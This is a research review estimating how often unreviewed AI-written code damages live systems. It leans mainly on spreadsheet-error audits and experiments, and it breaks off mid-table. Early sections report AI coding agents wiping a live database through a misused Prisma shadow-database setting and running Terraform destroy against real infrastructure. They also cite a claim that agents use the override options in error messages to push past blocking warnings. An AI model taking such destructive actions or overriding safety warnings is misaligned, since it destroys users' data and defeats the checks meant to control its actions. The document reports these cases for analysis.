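# How often unreviewed AI-generated code damages live systems: what error studies show

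## Errors, failures and damage: what is being counted

AI systems now write scripts, configuration files, database commands and program changes that act on running computer systems, and people often let that code run before anyone has read it. Nobody has directly counted how often this does harm, so an estimate has to draw on forty years of research on the mistakes non-programmers make in spreadsheets and other programs, experiments with server operators, records of failed changes, and recent tests of AI-generated code. These sources count different things in different units, and mixing them causes much of the confusion about the subject.

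### A wiped database

In late July 2026, a developer lost the contents of a website's database about ten minutes after connecting an AI coding agent to it. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5. The developer had been reworking some of the site's pages and had given the agent direct access to the live database and permission to run commands and repair problems. According to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), the agent wrote some temporary program files and ran commands from Prisma, a tool for managing databases. One of those commands works out how a database's structure needs to change, using a scratch "shadow database" that Prisma wipes without asking at the start of every run. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma wiped the live database.

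Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from outdated instructions. Nearly 130 entries about software tools disappeared, along with user accounts and reviews. The site was a personal project, and the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026).

A *fault* is a mistake in the code, whether or not it has had any effect. In the developer's case, it was the live address in the wrong field. A *failure* is the wrong behaviour that a fault causes, here a database that no longer held the site's content. *Damage* is a failure that loses money or data, interrupts service or reduces safety before somebody undoes it. Here it was the records that were never recovered and the unplanned work of rebuilding the site.

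Faults can exist for a long time without causing failures. The outdated rebuilding instructions had no entry for two of the tables, the ones for blog posts and access keys. That omission had no effect until Prisma replayed the instructions and both tables vanished. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, is the source of the standard engineering definitions. It calls such a fault dormant until something activates it. It uses "error" for the wrong internal state between a fault and a failure, and notes that many errors never reach the user. The system may have an intact copy of the bad data, or may overwrite the data before anything reads it. Spreadsheet researchers use "error" more loosely, for the mistake itself, so their error rates are rates of faults.

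The same fault can do very different amounts of damage. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi, a customer of the hosting company Railway, described running the same Prisma command with the live address in the same field. The post mentions no AI agent. This database served a working business and had no backup, and Railway's automated reply ruled out a restore. Avižienis and colleagues suggest grading failures by how long the outage lasts, how much data is corrupted and whether the data can be recovered. The two incidents differ greatly on the last criterion, but each would add one to a count of faults.

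Counting faults is sometimes a matter of judgement. In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the servers and database behind an online course platform. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev's own account (alexeyondata), includes more steps. The laptop lacked the state file, in which the tool Terraform records the cloud equipment it manages. Without it, Terraform started to duplicate everything. While cleaning up the duplicates, Grigorev's AI agent unpacked an old state file that listed the real platform, replaced the current one with it, and ran Terraform's "destroy" command. One could count the missing file, the swapped file and the destroy command as one fault or as three, but they led to only one failure. It took the platform down for about 24 hours and left Grigorev with a cloud bill roughly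 10% higher, although the hosting provider eventually restored the data.

Both AI incidents involved *operational code*, meaning code or commands that change a running system or its data, such as scripts, configuration, database queries, deployment files and working spreadsheets. A *live system* is one that real users or decisions depend on when the code runs. Code is *unreviewed* if no person other than its author has read it before it takes effect, so if an AI system wrote the code, no person has read it. Automated tests may find faults in the code, but they do not count as review.

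Grigorev's case is borderline under that last definition. The agent's message proposing the destroy command looked logical to Grigorev, who let the command run. The command's text contained no visible mistake. The list of equipment that Terraform was about to delete would have revealed the problem, but Grigorev had stopped checking such lists by hand.

### Why spreadsheets are the nearest precedent

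Long before AI agents, researchers were studying people who write small programs quickly to get some other job done. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) calls this end-user programming and defines it by intent, as writing a program mainly for one's own use. An accountant's spreadsheet fits the definition. So does a system administrator's script for connecting two systems, even if the administrator is a skilled programmer, because the script is only a means of keeping the network running. The paper cites a projection that by 2012 the United States would have fewer than 3 million professional programmers and more than 55 million people using spreadsheets and databases at work.

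Professionals and end users differ most in how they check their work. According to Ko and colleagues, professionals write down what a program should do and test it cautiously, while end users keep the requirements in their heads and are overconfident when they test. Someone who asks an agent to fix a database and lets it run the result is in much the same position as an end user, and often knows less about the code than a spreadsheet author knows about the formulas. The owner of the wiped website had "vibe coded" it, meaning that AI models wrote the program from plain-language requests.

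People also act on spreadsheets directly. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has collected studies of spreadsheet errors for decades. His *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000) cites a survey that asked 256 spreadsheet developers to describe one of their spreadsheets. Testing was fairly rare, and 42% named their chief executive as the most senior user of the spreadsheet's data. Ko and colleagues mention a Texas oil firm that lost millions of dollars in an acquisition because of one faulty formula. Panko adds that an error in almost any cell of a spreadsheet makes the final figure wrong, whereas a spelling mistake seldom spoils a letter.

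The spreadsheet studies are a better guide to how often people make and overlook faults than to how often a fault does damage. A spreadsheet usually informs a decision, so someone may notice that a total looks odd before any money is lost, whereas a database command acts at once. But many faulty commands do nothing, because the database rejects errors such as a misspelt table name. A faulty formula generally produces a plausible number, and people can go on using it for years.

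### Base error rates

The case for applying spreadsheet results to code rests on a finding from research on human error. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that in the 1980s, researchers in separate fields noticed that people make mistakes at nearly the same rate in tasks of similar mental difficulty. They expressed this as a *base error rate*, the long-run number of errors per 100 actions of a given kind. Panko puts the usual range at 1 to 5 errors per 100 for simple but non-trivial actions, such as writing, calculating and writing program statements. The rate is lower for easier actions such as flipping switches, where people make a mistake about once in 200 times.

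Panko's strongest support comes from industrial programming, where companies have long practised *inspection*, the systematic reading of code line by line to find faults. Four large collections of inspection data give these rates:

| Inspection data | Published | Faults per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|
| More than 6,000 inspections in industry | 1993 | 1.9 |
| National Software Quality Experiment | 1994 | 2.0 |
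| 2,500 inspections at Cisco Systems | 2006 | 3.2 |
| AT&T, 2.5 million lines over eight releases | 1986 | 3.7 |

Laboratory studies of people building spreadsheets average 3.9 faults per 100 cells, just above the top of the table. The agreement is impressive for work done with different tools over several decades, but it is only approximate. The highest industrial rate is almost twice the lowest, and a range of 1% to 5% allows a fivefold difference.

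A line rate is the number of faults inspectors found divided by the number of lines they read. Inspectors miss some faults, so the true rate in the inspected code is higher. The rate in finished software is much lower, because testing removes many of the faults. Panko's 2000 paper cites an estimate that faults remain in 0.1% to 0.3% of lines after several stages of testing. Rates of 2% and 0.2% may therefore describe the same program before and after testing. A command that an agent runs seconds after writing it has had none of that testing, so the fair comparison would be the human rate before testing.

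Lines of code also vary in risk. Some contain only a closing bracket, while the command that emptied the 22 tables took up a single line.

Error rates also depend on working conditions. Panko reproduces multipliers that Swain and Guttman published in 1983. For a task that calls for diagnosis and decisions, moderately high stress multiplies the normal error rate by 5 for a practised worker and by 10 for someone with less than six months' experience. A normal rate of 1.2% would rise to 6% and 12% respectively, which is relevant to repairing a live system during an outage. Under good conditions, novices make about twice as many mistakes as practised workers on tasks that call for diagnosis and decisions, and the multipliers show no difference between them on step-by-step procedures.

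All of these measurements are of people. They are a useful baseline because they show how a careful human author would do on the same job, but the rate for an AI system has to come from tests of AI systems.

### From one step to many

A rate of 1% sounds small until a piece of work has many steps. Suppose each step has a probability *p* of containing a fault. The chance that one step is clean is 1 − *p*. If the steps are independent of each other, the chance that *n* steps are all clean is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, and whatever remains is the chance that something is wrong somewhere:

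P(at least one fault) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Fault rate per step | 25 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 72% | 99% |

The formula also converts a fault rate per line into a fault rate per script. At 2 faults per 100 lines, a 50-line script has a 64% chance of containing at least one, so "2% of lines" and "about two-thirds of scripts" can describe the same quality of work. If testing lowers the rate to 0.2 faults per 100 lines, the chance falls to about 10%.

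Panko used this kind of reasoning in 2000 to argue that most large spreadsheets would contain errors unless developers reduced their error rate to about one in ten thousand cells. The average spreadsheet in one survey he cites had 6,000 cells. At one fault per 10,000 cells, the formula gives a spreadsheet of that size a 45% chance of containing a fault, which supports his claim.

But those 6,000 cells were probably not 6,000 independent steps. People usually write a spreadsheet formula once and copy it down a column. An error in the original appears in every copy, while copies of a correct formula are usually correct. So *n* should be closer to the number of original formulas, which Panko calls root formulas, with some allowance for copying mistakes. The error rate must use the same unit, because multiplying a rate per original formula by the number of cells greatly overstates the risk.

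Machine-written code may break the independence assumption more severely, because a model that gets one database setting wrong can repeat the error in every script it writes, for every customer. The average number of faults, *n* times *p*, is the same whether or not the faults are independent. But when faults cluster, more scripts have no faults and the faulty ones have several each. In the extreme case, where all 100 steps are right or wrong together, a 1% fault rate gives a 1% chance of at least one fault instead of 63%. Real code should fall somewhere between those figures, but the formula alone cannot determine where.

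There is some evidence that agents repeat the same destructive mistakes. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, writes that most data loss caused by agents comes from a few commands that change a database's structure. When a warning blocks one of these commands, the tool's error message often includes the option that overrides the warning, and an agent trying to finish its task uses it. Madden works on Prisma and was introducing a version without the shadow database, so he had a product to promote, and he gives no counts. Still, the Railway customer's post shows the same mistake on an unrelated system. Repeated faults are easier to prevent because one change to a tool can remove them everywhere, but until someone makes that change, they can affect many live systems in the same way.

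### From fault to damage

Even a perfect count of faults would not be enough to show how often changes do damage. For a change to do damage, its author has to make a fault, every check has to miss it, the fault has to take effect on the live system, and the effect has to do harm before anyone can undo it. The chance of damage is the product of the probabilities of these four events, each conditional on the earlier ones having happened. The multiplication therefore holds even when the events influence one another, as when a hurried author both makes more faults and skips the backup.

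Different kinds of evidence cover different parts of the chain from fault to failure to damage. Experiments and inspections count faults, including many that would never have caused a failure. Company records mostly start with failures, because nobody has a reason to record a fault that never takes effect. News reports of wiped databases describe the damage but leave out how many changes ran without trouble the same day.

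## Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use

Auditors of working spreadsheets look for errors in files that people already use. Their audits are the source of a claim often repeated to professionals, that about nine in ten spreadsheets contain errors. The Society of Actuaries (2008) printed a typical version in a newsletter, citing Panko's finding of errors in 94% of audited spreadsheets. That figure comes from fewer than 100 files, and how far it applies to other spreadsheets depends on who chose those files and what the auditors counted as an error.

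### How an audit works

A spreadsheet auditor works out what each sheet is for, then checks whether its formulas refer to the right cells and do the right calculation. *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) describes the few procedures that earlier auditors had written down. At the telephone company NYNEX, teams of three went through a large budgeting spreadsheet module by module. They could question the developer, and they ran test data through parts of the file. British tax inspectors at HM Customs and Excise traced the chain of cells from the inputs to the final figure, checked the copied formulas, and then went through 14 kinds of high-risk cell. They inspected in detail only the small share of files they received that seemed likely to contain a costly error.

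In a laboratory, a researcher can plant ten errors in a spreadsheet and count how many a subject finds. Nobody knows the total in a working file, so an auditor who has found ten errors cannot tell whether two or twenty remain. Some errors cannot be seen in the file itself, such as a cost the developer forgot to include or a sales figure copied wrongly from an invoice. Pryor (2008), in *Correctness is not enough*, used published error rates to predict how likely several spreadsheets were to contain an error, but then found it difficult to establish whether they did.

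Auditors can also mistake correct formulas for errors, since a formula that looks odd to an outsider may be exactly what the developer intended. An audit figure is therefore a minimum only if the errors it counts are real, and often only the developer can confirm that.

### The audits behind the 94%

Panko pools six sets of audits, covering 85 spreadsheets, and puts the work at several days per spreadsheet. Hicks reported the NYNEX inspection. Lukasik checked two models by rebuilding them in a financial modelling language, and Butler worked for Customs and Excise. The rest were commercial audits by Coopers & Lybrand, KPMG and Mercer, where Lawrence and Lee described 30 of them. An earlier version of the table, which Panko and Ordway (2008) published in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, includes notes on what some of the audits counted:

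| Audit | Spreadsheets | With errors | Which spreadsheets | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks, 1995 | 1 | 100% | NYNEX's capital budgeting model, 3,856 cells | Any cell with an error of its own |
| Coopers & Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | 91% | Commercial audits, over 150 rows | A final result off by at least 5% |
| KPMG, 1998 | 22 | 91% | Commercial audits | An error that could affect a decision |
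| Lukasik, 1998 | 2 | 100% | Models of 2,270 and 7,027 cells | Any cell with an error of its own |
| Butler, 2000 | 7 | 86% | Spreadsheets submitted with British tax returns | An error large enough to require more tax |
| Lawrence and Lee, 2004 | 30 | 100% | The 30 most financially significant of a year's audits at Mercer | Any "issue" the auditor raised |

These percentages work out to 80 of 85 spreadsheets. None of the six sets was a random sample. Commercial audits account for 75 of the files, and Pryor points out that the reasons for commissioning an audit can bias the figure either way. A company may send out the spreadsheets it suspects, which would raise the share with errors, or the ones it depends on most, which its own staff may already have checked more carefully.

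The share of spreadsheets with errors also depends on which errors count. Coopers & Lybrand, KPMG and Butler ignored small errors, so the share of their files with any error at all was probably higher than the table shows. In 2003, Panko interviewed two British auditors who each audited about three dozen spreadsheets a year, many of them because the law required it. Both said they had never seen a major spreadsheet without errors, but they estimated that only about 5% had errors that would have had major consequences if nobody had caught them. Panko and Ordway suspect that these auditors, who worked alone, caught half of the errors or fewer.

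The most detailed criticism of the pooled figures comes from the Dartmouth College researchers Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*. They examined a version of the pool with 88 spreadsheets, which also included three large files from an industrial firm. Three of the seven sources were unpublished, and most of the seven contained little or no information about what the auditors had counted or how they had looked for it.

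Their strongest objection is to the *cell error rate*, the share of formula cells that contain a fault. Panko's average of 5.2% came from the 43 spreadsheets with a known rate, and 30 of those were the Mercer files. Lawrence and Lee had recorded the share of original formulas that an auditor wanted to discuss with the developer after a first look, which averaged 6.9%. The developers then revised their models an average of six times before completing them, so this figure does not measure errors in finished spreadsheets. Without the Mercer files, Panko's average falls to 1.3% and is based on only 13 spreadsheets.

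The same objection barely changes the share of files with errors. Without the Mercer files, 55 of the 85 remain, and 50 of those (91%) contain errors. A large file counts even if it has only one fault, so the share stays high when the estimated number of faults drops by three-quarters.

The cell error rate in the three industrial files depends heavily on what counts as an error. According to Powell and colleagues, Clermont audited the files and found errors in 1,832 of 60,446 cells, or 3%. Only 241 cells, or 0.4%, had quantitative errors, which make a number wrong. Clermont reported no wrong result serious enough to have hurt the company badly.

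### Wider reviews with lower figures

In 2000 Panko published a broader table in which only 24% of spreadsheets had errors. (The studies in it add up to 347 spreadsheets, although the table gives the total as 367.) Nearly four-fifths of the spreadsheets came from an earlier report by Butler, which covered 273 from small businesses' tax returns. Of those, 11% had errors that meant more tax was due. *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making* (Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann, 2005) cites another review of a dozen studies, in which the simple average share of spreadsheets with errors was 46%.

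Panko's explanation is that the older audits used techniques unlikely to catch most errors. That is plausible for some audits, such as a 1993 study by Cragg and King in which one auditor spent about two hours on each of 20 spreadsheets and found errors in five. The explanation fits the tax audits less well. Powell and colleagues write that Butler used the same procedure for the 273 files as for the seven in the later pool, and both times he counted only errors that affected the tax due. Yet 11% of the first group had errors, compared with 86% of the second. A change in which files the inspectors examined would explain the increase better than a change in method, though seven files are too few to be sure.

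In a 1987 audit of 19 spreadsheets, Davies and Ikin found major errors in four and no errors in five, so the remaining ten presumably had minor ones. Panko's table from 2000 gives an error rate of 21%, which includes only the spreadsheets with major errors. Including those with minor errors would raise the rate to 74%.

### The Dartmouth audit of 50 spreadsheets

In *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009) audited 50 spreadsheets using a written procedure that other researchers could repeat. The spreadsheets came from consulting companies, a bank, a college, an energy company, a state agency, business school contacts and software companies' websites, with no more than five from any one source. The researchers asked for important, finished files that had been in use for some time. They left out files that were very small or trivially simple, and some with complex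 macros or broken links. The median file had 1,294 formulas, and the largest had 63,731.

The auditors were students and recent graduates with several years' experience of Excel and about ten hours of training. They first ran two commercial checking programs on each file. One draws a map of every sheet that marks each cell as a label, a number or a formula and shows which formulas are copies. This makes a typed number in the middle of a column of formulas stand out. The auditors checked whatever the programs flagged, read all the remaining formulas, and altered some inputs to see how the results changed. The senior researchers then decided which of the reported errors to keep.

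Deciding what to call an error took months. The team began with a category for poor practice and dropped it because no two auditors could agree on specific cases. They settled on six types of error, then went back and sorted every case into wrong results and poor practices after all. Typing a number directly into a formula is usually only poor practice. But in one kind of case, an input sheet listed inflation as 4% while a formula used 3.5%, and the team counted that as a wrong result even though the formula might have had the right number. Their two definitions give these results:

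| | All errors | Wrong results only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mistakes | 483 | 281 |
| Formula cells affected | 4,855 | 2,353 |
| Share of all 270,722 formula cells | 1.79% | 0.87% |
| Spreadsheets with at least one | 47 of 50 (94%) | 43 of 50 (86%) |
| Highest cell error rate in one spreadsheet | 28% | 17% |

The researchers concluded that about 1% of formulas in working spreadsheets are wrong, well below the conventional estimate of 5%. They also rejected the idea that the rate is similar across spreadsheets. On the broader definition of an error, 46% of the files had cell error rates below 2%, but 30% had rates of 5% or more.

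The Dartmouth rates count every copied cell, and each mistake affected ten cells on average. The median file had between 105 and 193 original formulas, depending on which program counted them. The median file with errors had seven separate mistakes. Dividing one median by the other gives a crude estimate of roughly 4 to 7 mistakes per 100 original formulas, or perhaps 2 to 4 counting only those that produced wrong results. These figures are close to Panko's usual range of 1% to 5%. The rate per cell is lower partly because it includes thousands of correct copies.

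The audit almost certainly missed errors. The auditors had no access to the developers, so they passed any suspicious formula unless they were confident it was wrong. They could rarely detect wrong input data, which accounted for only 6 of the 483 mistakes they found. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) adds that they spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each file, including paperwork, and may have missed many of the human errors that software cannot detect. By comparison, the audits that Panko pooled took days.

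Software-generated maps led auditors to 44% of the mistakes, automated tests led them to another 37%, and reading the formulas led them to the last 18%. Reading would have found more if it had come first. The main testing program would have performed poorly on its own. Powell and colleagues report that 90% of its warnings were false alarms and that it missed 64% of the cells the team eventually classed as errors.

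### Which errors changed the result

In a separate study published in 2007, the same researchers examined how much spreadsheet errors matter. Two consulting companies, a very large financial services firm, a manufacturer and a college each volunteered five spreadsheets. The files had to be fairly large, less than a year old and well understood by the people who supplied them. Two researchers examined each file independently and combined their lists of suspected problems. This time they took the list to the developer, who helped sort it into errors, poor practices and false alarms. The researchers then corrected each error and recorded how much the relevant result changed.

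The researchers raised 381 issues, of which 117 turned out to be errors. Correcting 47 of those changed nothing, and correcting the other 70 changed a result. Croll (2008), in *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence*, reprints the findings for each file, which add up as follows:

| Organisation | Confirmed errors | Errors that changed a result | Spreadsheets with such an error | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
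| 1 | 17 | 8 | 2 of 5 | $110 million |
| 2 | 23 | 17 | 4 of 5 | $74 million |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 2 of 5 | $4.9 million |
| 4 | 70 | 41 | 3 of 5 | $13 million |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 5 | None |

Fewer than a third of the issues still counted as errors after discussion with the developer. Developers have some motive to defend their work, so a few real errors may have been classed as "poor practice". Still, the result suggests that any audit that counts an outsider's suspicions may overstate the number of errors. If Mercer's auditors were right about as often, about 2% of formulas would have errors, compared with the 6.9% in which they found issues.

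Sixty percent of the confirmed errors changed a result. That share was fairly steady, from 47% to 74% in the four organisations that had any errors, even though the number of errors differed tenfold. The other 40% were dormant faults, such as an IF formula that gives the right answer with today's inputs but would give a wrong one with others.

Croll lists the largest change for ten of the 11 affected spreadsheets, and the amounts range from $220,000 to $110 million. As a percentage of the result, the largest change in a file ranged from 3.6% to 416%. A large percentage did not always mean a large sum. For example, the largest errors in one file from organisation 4 were 142% and $270,000. The ten amounts add up to more than $259 million in wrong figures, but the study did not trace whether anybody lost money by relying on them.

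Auditors often treat an error of 5% in a key figure as large enough to matter to an investor. Nine of the 25 spreadsheets (36%) had at least one error that large. Coopers & Lybrand, using a similar threshold, had reported a rate of 91%. Better spreadsheets, a different choice of files or stricter confirmation of errors could each explain part of the gap, but the published details are not enough to tell how much.

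Organisation 5 was a small consulting company whose files the researchers called "works of art". Croll, who chaired a European group on spreadsheet risk, calculated that five error-free files would occur in one organisation by chance only about 0.03% of the time. The true odds must be less extreme, because Croll singled out the company after seeing its results, and the five files were probably written by some of the same people with similar habits. The company also chose which files to send. Croll suspected that the company repeatedly tested its files cell by cell, but had no record of how it worked. The case does show that people can produce substantial spreadsheets in which two outside examiners find nothing wrong.

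### How large ordinary spreadsheets are

Larger spreadsheets are more likely to contain a fault, so the audit results apply to spreadsheets in general only if the audited files were of ordinary size. Two large collections give an idea of the usual size in companies. Researchers extracted more than 15,000 spreadsheets from the email archive left by the energy company Enron after its bankruptcy. According to Panko, 9,120 of them contained formulas, about 20.3 million in total, an average of 2,200 per file. McDaid and colleagues counted 65,806 spreadsheets on departmental servers in two organisations and found an average of more than 4,000 formulas per spreadsheet.

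Panko takes these averages as proof that large spreadsheets are common. There must be many of them, but a few huge files can pull an average far above the typical size. In the Dartmouth sample, the average was about 5,400 formulas, four times the median, and a single file held almost a quarter of the formulas. Jansen (2015), in *Enron versus EUSES*, found that most of the Enron files were not large and that their formulas were relatively simple. Jansen found much the same in EUSES, an older collection that researchers often use.

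The audits support the "nine in ten" figure for large business spreadsheets that somebody considered important, if any fault counts. They do not support it for the files on a typical company server, because auditors have left out the small ones. At one fault per 100 original formulas, a file with ten original formulas would have only about a 10% chance of containing a fault.

The claim also does not hold for spreadsheets whose results are known to be wrong. The study that asked the developers found a confirmed error in 64% of the files and one that changed a result in 44%. Those figures may be too low, since the organisations picked the files and the examiners could have missed errors. Still, this is the only study here in which developers reviewed the errors and researchers measured the effect of correcting them.

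### Whether the errors led to bad decisions

Caulkins and colleagues interviewed 45 executives, managers and analysts in companies, government and non-profit organisations to find out whether spreadsheet errors lead to bad decisions. They recruited through personal contacts, partly because people may not admit bad decisions to a stranger. The sample is therefore not representative, and the answers depend on the interviewees' memory and candour.

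All but one of the 45 interviewees had come across spreadsheet errors. Most could describe errors that had led directly to losses or bad decisions. One large non-profit had calculated returns with a faulty worksheet for several years, affecting contracts worth about $10 million. The interviewers also heard of managers who had lost their jobs over poor spreadsheet checking.

Of the 44 people whose answers the researchers could classify, 25 considered spreadsheet errors a significant threat to decisions. Ten used spreadsheets to inform decisions but were not particularly worried, and nine did not use them very directly for decisions. Many of those who were not worried trusted people to notice a serious mistake. They said that a spreadsheet was one input among several and that an experienced manager would question a figure that made no sense.

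That confidence rested mainly on what the interviewees called a "sniff test", a quick look at whether the final figures seemed reasonable. Forty-three of the 45 relied on it. But in one case, several people had looked at the figures without noticing an error worth several million dollars, which an analyst found by luck the night before a board presentation. A formula pointed to a blank cell and left out a large part of the analysis.

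About three-quarters of the interviewees said that someone other than the developer reviewed their spreadsheets, but only 13% used test cases and 7% used auditing software. At least eight described cases where the most important spreadsheets got less review than ordinary ones. An executive might do a one-off analysis alone, the file might be too confidential to share, or the decision might be too urgent to wait for a review.

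The most widely reported problem in the interviews was inaccurate data, which 76% of interviewees had encountered and the Dartmouth auditors could rarely detect. Interviewees reported only whether they had met each kind of error, so the figure cannot be converted into an error rate, but it suggests that audits of formulas miss a common cause of wrong results.

In a few organisations, spreadsheets generated bills or payments automatically, without anyone intervening. At one health insurer, a database began recording prescriptions in different pill units, but a spreadsheet that used the data still assumed the old units, so the insurer automatically paid reimbursements that were too high.

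## Experiments in which people build spreadsheets or operate servers

Auditors of working spreadsheets never learn how many errors they missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting a task whose answer they already know. In a typical spreadsheet experiment, people build a spreadsheet to solve a short written business problem, and the researchers trace every wrong figure to the mistake that caused it. In the most similar experiment with servers, the researchers knew how the service should behave and recorded every command the operators typed.

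Laboratory tasks are artificial. Powell and colleagues point out that one person builds an experimental spreadsheet in a short time and rarely uses it, whereas company spreadsheets are typically large, and teams develop them over a long period and use them repeatedly. Experiments therefore measure errors in new work that nobody else has checked. Their results are a poor guide to errors in a finished budget model, but a better guide to errors in a script that an AI agent writes and immediately runs.

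### Errors in newly built spreadsheets

In 1987, Brown and Gould asked nine highly experienced spreadsheet developers to build three spreadsheets each, and filmed them and recorded their keystrokes. According to Panko's 2016 review, 44% of the 27 spreadsheets contained errors, or 63% if omissions are included, where the developer left out something the problem called for. Powell and colleagues list 17 errors from the experiment, of which 11 were in formulas and only three were mistyped entries.

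Panko and his colleague Halverson later sorted errors into mechanical errors, logic errors and omissions. Mechanical errors are slips, such as typing a wrong number or clicking on the wrong cell. Logic errors come from choosing the wrong calculation or expressing the right one incorrectly.

Panko (1996), in *Hitting the Wall*, gave 72 business students a deliberately easy problem. They had 45 minutes at home to build a spreadsheet that priced the construction of a wall, once in brick and once in lava rock. They needed only to calculate volume, working hours, wages and a profit margin, and the model solution had 25 cells. The students made 30 errors in total, or 1.7 per 100 cells, but 27 of the 72 spreadsheets (38%) gave a wrong answer.

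Eleven of the 30 errors were omissions of the same detail, that each crew had two workers, which appeared in the problem just before the number of days and the length of the working day. Six more errors were other omissions, and the remaining 13 were logic errors. Panko counted no mechanical errors, although some of the logic errors may have begun as slips. Later, after a short lesson on correcting spreadsheets, 19 of the students with wrong answers tried to correct their own, and three succeeded.

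These results can be used to check the formula for combining error rates. If errors were independent, a 1.7% error rate over 25 cells would make about 35% of the spreadsheets wrong, close to the actual 38%. In another experiment, students working alone on a harder problem of 42 cells made errors in 5.6% of them. If those errors were independent, 91% of the spreadsheets would have been wrong, but only 79% were, so the errors must have been somewhat concentrated in the worst spreadsheets. The formula is therefore a fair approximation for small pieces of human work.

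The mix of errors depends on the task. Panko gives the shares for two experiments, the second of which used the wall problem again:

| Type of error | Income statement | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 45% | 44% |
| Omission | 31% | 53% |
| Mechanical | 23% | 3% |

Panko attributes the large share of omissions to the wording of the wall problem. If he is right, a single crowded passage in a request can become the main source of errors in the result.

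Panko's pooled rate of 3.9 faults per 100 cells comes from 14 experiments in which 967 people worked alone. It probably averages quite different measurements. In his list from 2000, the rates range from 1% to 21%. Some researchers counted errors only in formula cells, others only in cells that linked one sheet to another, and two counted errors before people had a chance to correct them. In that list, 51% of the spreadsheets contained errors, although most had only 25 to 50 cells.

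Error counts are much higher when they include errors that people later correct. For *Errors in Spreadsheet Use*, Floyd and Pyun (1987) filmed 14 experienced users entering and modifying spreadsheets. The users made more than 450 errors in four tasks, or about eight per person per task. Powell and colleagues cite three experiments that counted errors as people typed their formulas and found them in 11% to 21% of cells. People corrected most of these errors immediately.

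An error rate that leaves out corrected mistakes, such as Panko's 1.7% for the wall problem, can understate the risk for operational code. A spreadsheet mistake that is corrected after two seconds does no harm, but a mistaken command on a live system may already have run by then.

### Experience, teamwork and confidence

Experience helps less than most people expect. Panko and Sprague gave the wall problem to three groups of students. Panko reports that undergraduates made errors in 2.2% of cells, business graduate students with little spreadsheet experience at work in 2.1%, and graduate students with at least 250 hours of experience in 1.1%. The differences were not statistically significant, so Panko treats the groups as alike. But the experienced group had only 17 people, four of whom got the problem wrong, so the study can't rule out that experience halves the error rate. A halving would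 match the two-to-one ratio between novices and experienced people that Panko reports from other fields.

Working in a group helps more, if the group is large enough. Panko and Halverson (1996), in *Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?*, had 132 students build an income statement alone, in pairs or in fours, with each group sharing one spreadsheet. Panko and Halverson (2001), in *An Experiment In Collaborative Spreadsheet Development*, compared individuals with groups of three, who made 78% fewer errors. The problem in the second experiment was slightly easier, so the two halves of this table are not directly comparable:

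| Builders | Spreadsheets | With errors | Errors per 100 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person (1996) | 42 | 79% | 5.6 |
| Two people (1996) | 23 | 78% | 3.8 |
| Four people (1996) | 11 | 64% | 1.9 |
| One person (2001) | 35 | 86% | 4.6 |
| Three people (2001) | 15 | 27% | 1.0 |

The difference between pairs and individuals in 1996 could have been due to chance. Groups were good at catching omissions and logic errors that are obvious once pointed out. They were poor at catching what Panko and Halverson call Cassandra errors, which one member may notice but cannot prove to the others. They also missed some slips because the person at the keyboard typed quickly and the others were often looking away.

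In the later experiment, the groups that worked together most smoothly and were happiest with the process were significantly more likely to make errors. The paper's abstract gives no reason for this. One possibility is that arguments slow a group down when someone has noticed a problem.

People are also poor at judging whether they have made an error. All nine of Brown and Gould's developers made at least one, yet on average they rated themselves "quite confident" in their spreadsheets. Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, asked students to estimate the chance that they had made an error. Those who had worked alone estimated 18% on average, but 86% of them had made one. Groups of three estimated 13%, and 27% of the groups had made one. When Panko showed one class the results and asked who thought they were among the few with correct spreadsheets, well over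 half of those who had worked alone raised their hands.

In a second experiment, Panko told some students how often earlier students had failed on the same two problems. Seven of the 28 warned students (25%) got both problems right, compared with two of the 27 unwarned students (7%). Panko presents this as more than a tripling. With so few successes, the difference only just passes a one-sided statistical test, so the warning may have helped much less than that or not at all.

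The same students underestimated how quickly the chance of an error grows with the number of cells. They estimated a 12.5% chance of an error in any one cell, three times Panko's average. At that rate, the larger problem would have come out wrong 99.6% of the time, but their estimates for whole spreadsheets were far lower. They also grew more confident as they worked, and their average estimate of the chance of an error fell from 49% beforehand to 38% afterwards. Panko thinks people who catch some of their own mistakes conclude that they are good at catching them.

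### Changing a spreadsheet that already works

In experiments, people add errors when they edit a spreadsheet, which is relevant because much operational code changes something that already works. Powell and colleagues describe a study by Teo and Tan in which people built a spreadsheet and then altered some of its inputs to answer further questions. While making these changes, they corrected 39% of their earlier mechanical errors and 30% of their logic errors and omissions, but they introduced so many new errors that the total rose.

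*Kale* (Coblenz, Yim and colleagues, 2026) studied spreadsheet edits that look harmless but break formulas elsewhere in the file. For example, if someone inserts a new row just above row 2, a formula that adds up rows 2 to 7 will usually leave it out. When the researchers asked five graduate students what would happen, none knew.

They then gave 12 people four tasks in Google Sheets, based on real spreadsheets. The participants were mostly students or recent graduates, and rated their own experience at 5.5 out of 10 on average. Each task had them write or use formulas and then rearrange the data. The researchers recorded whether people avoided the resulting error, noticed and repaired it, or left it in:

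| Edit | What it can break | People who left the error in |
|---|---|---|
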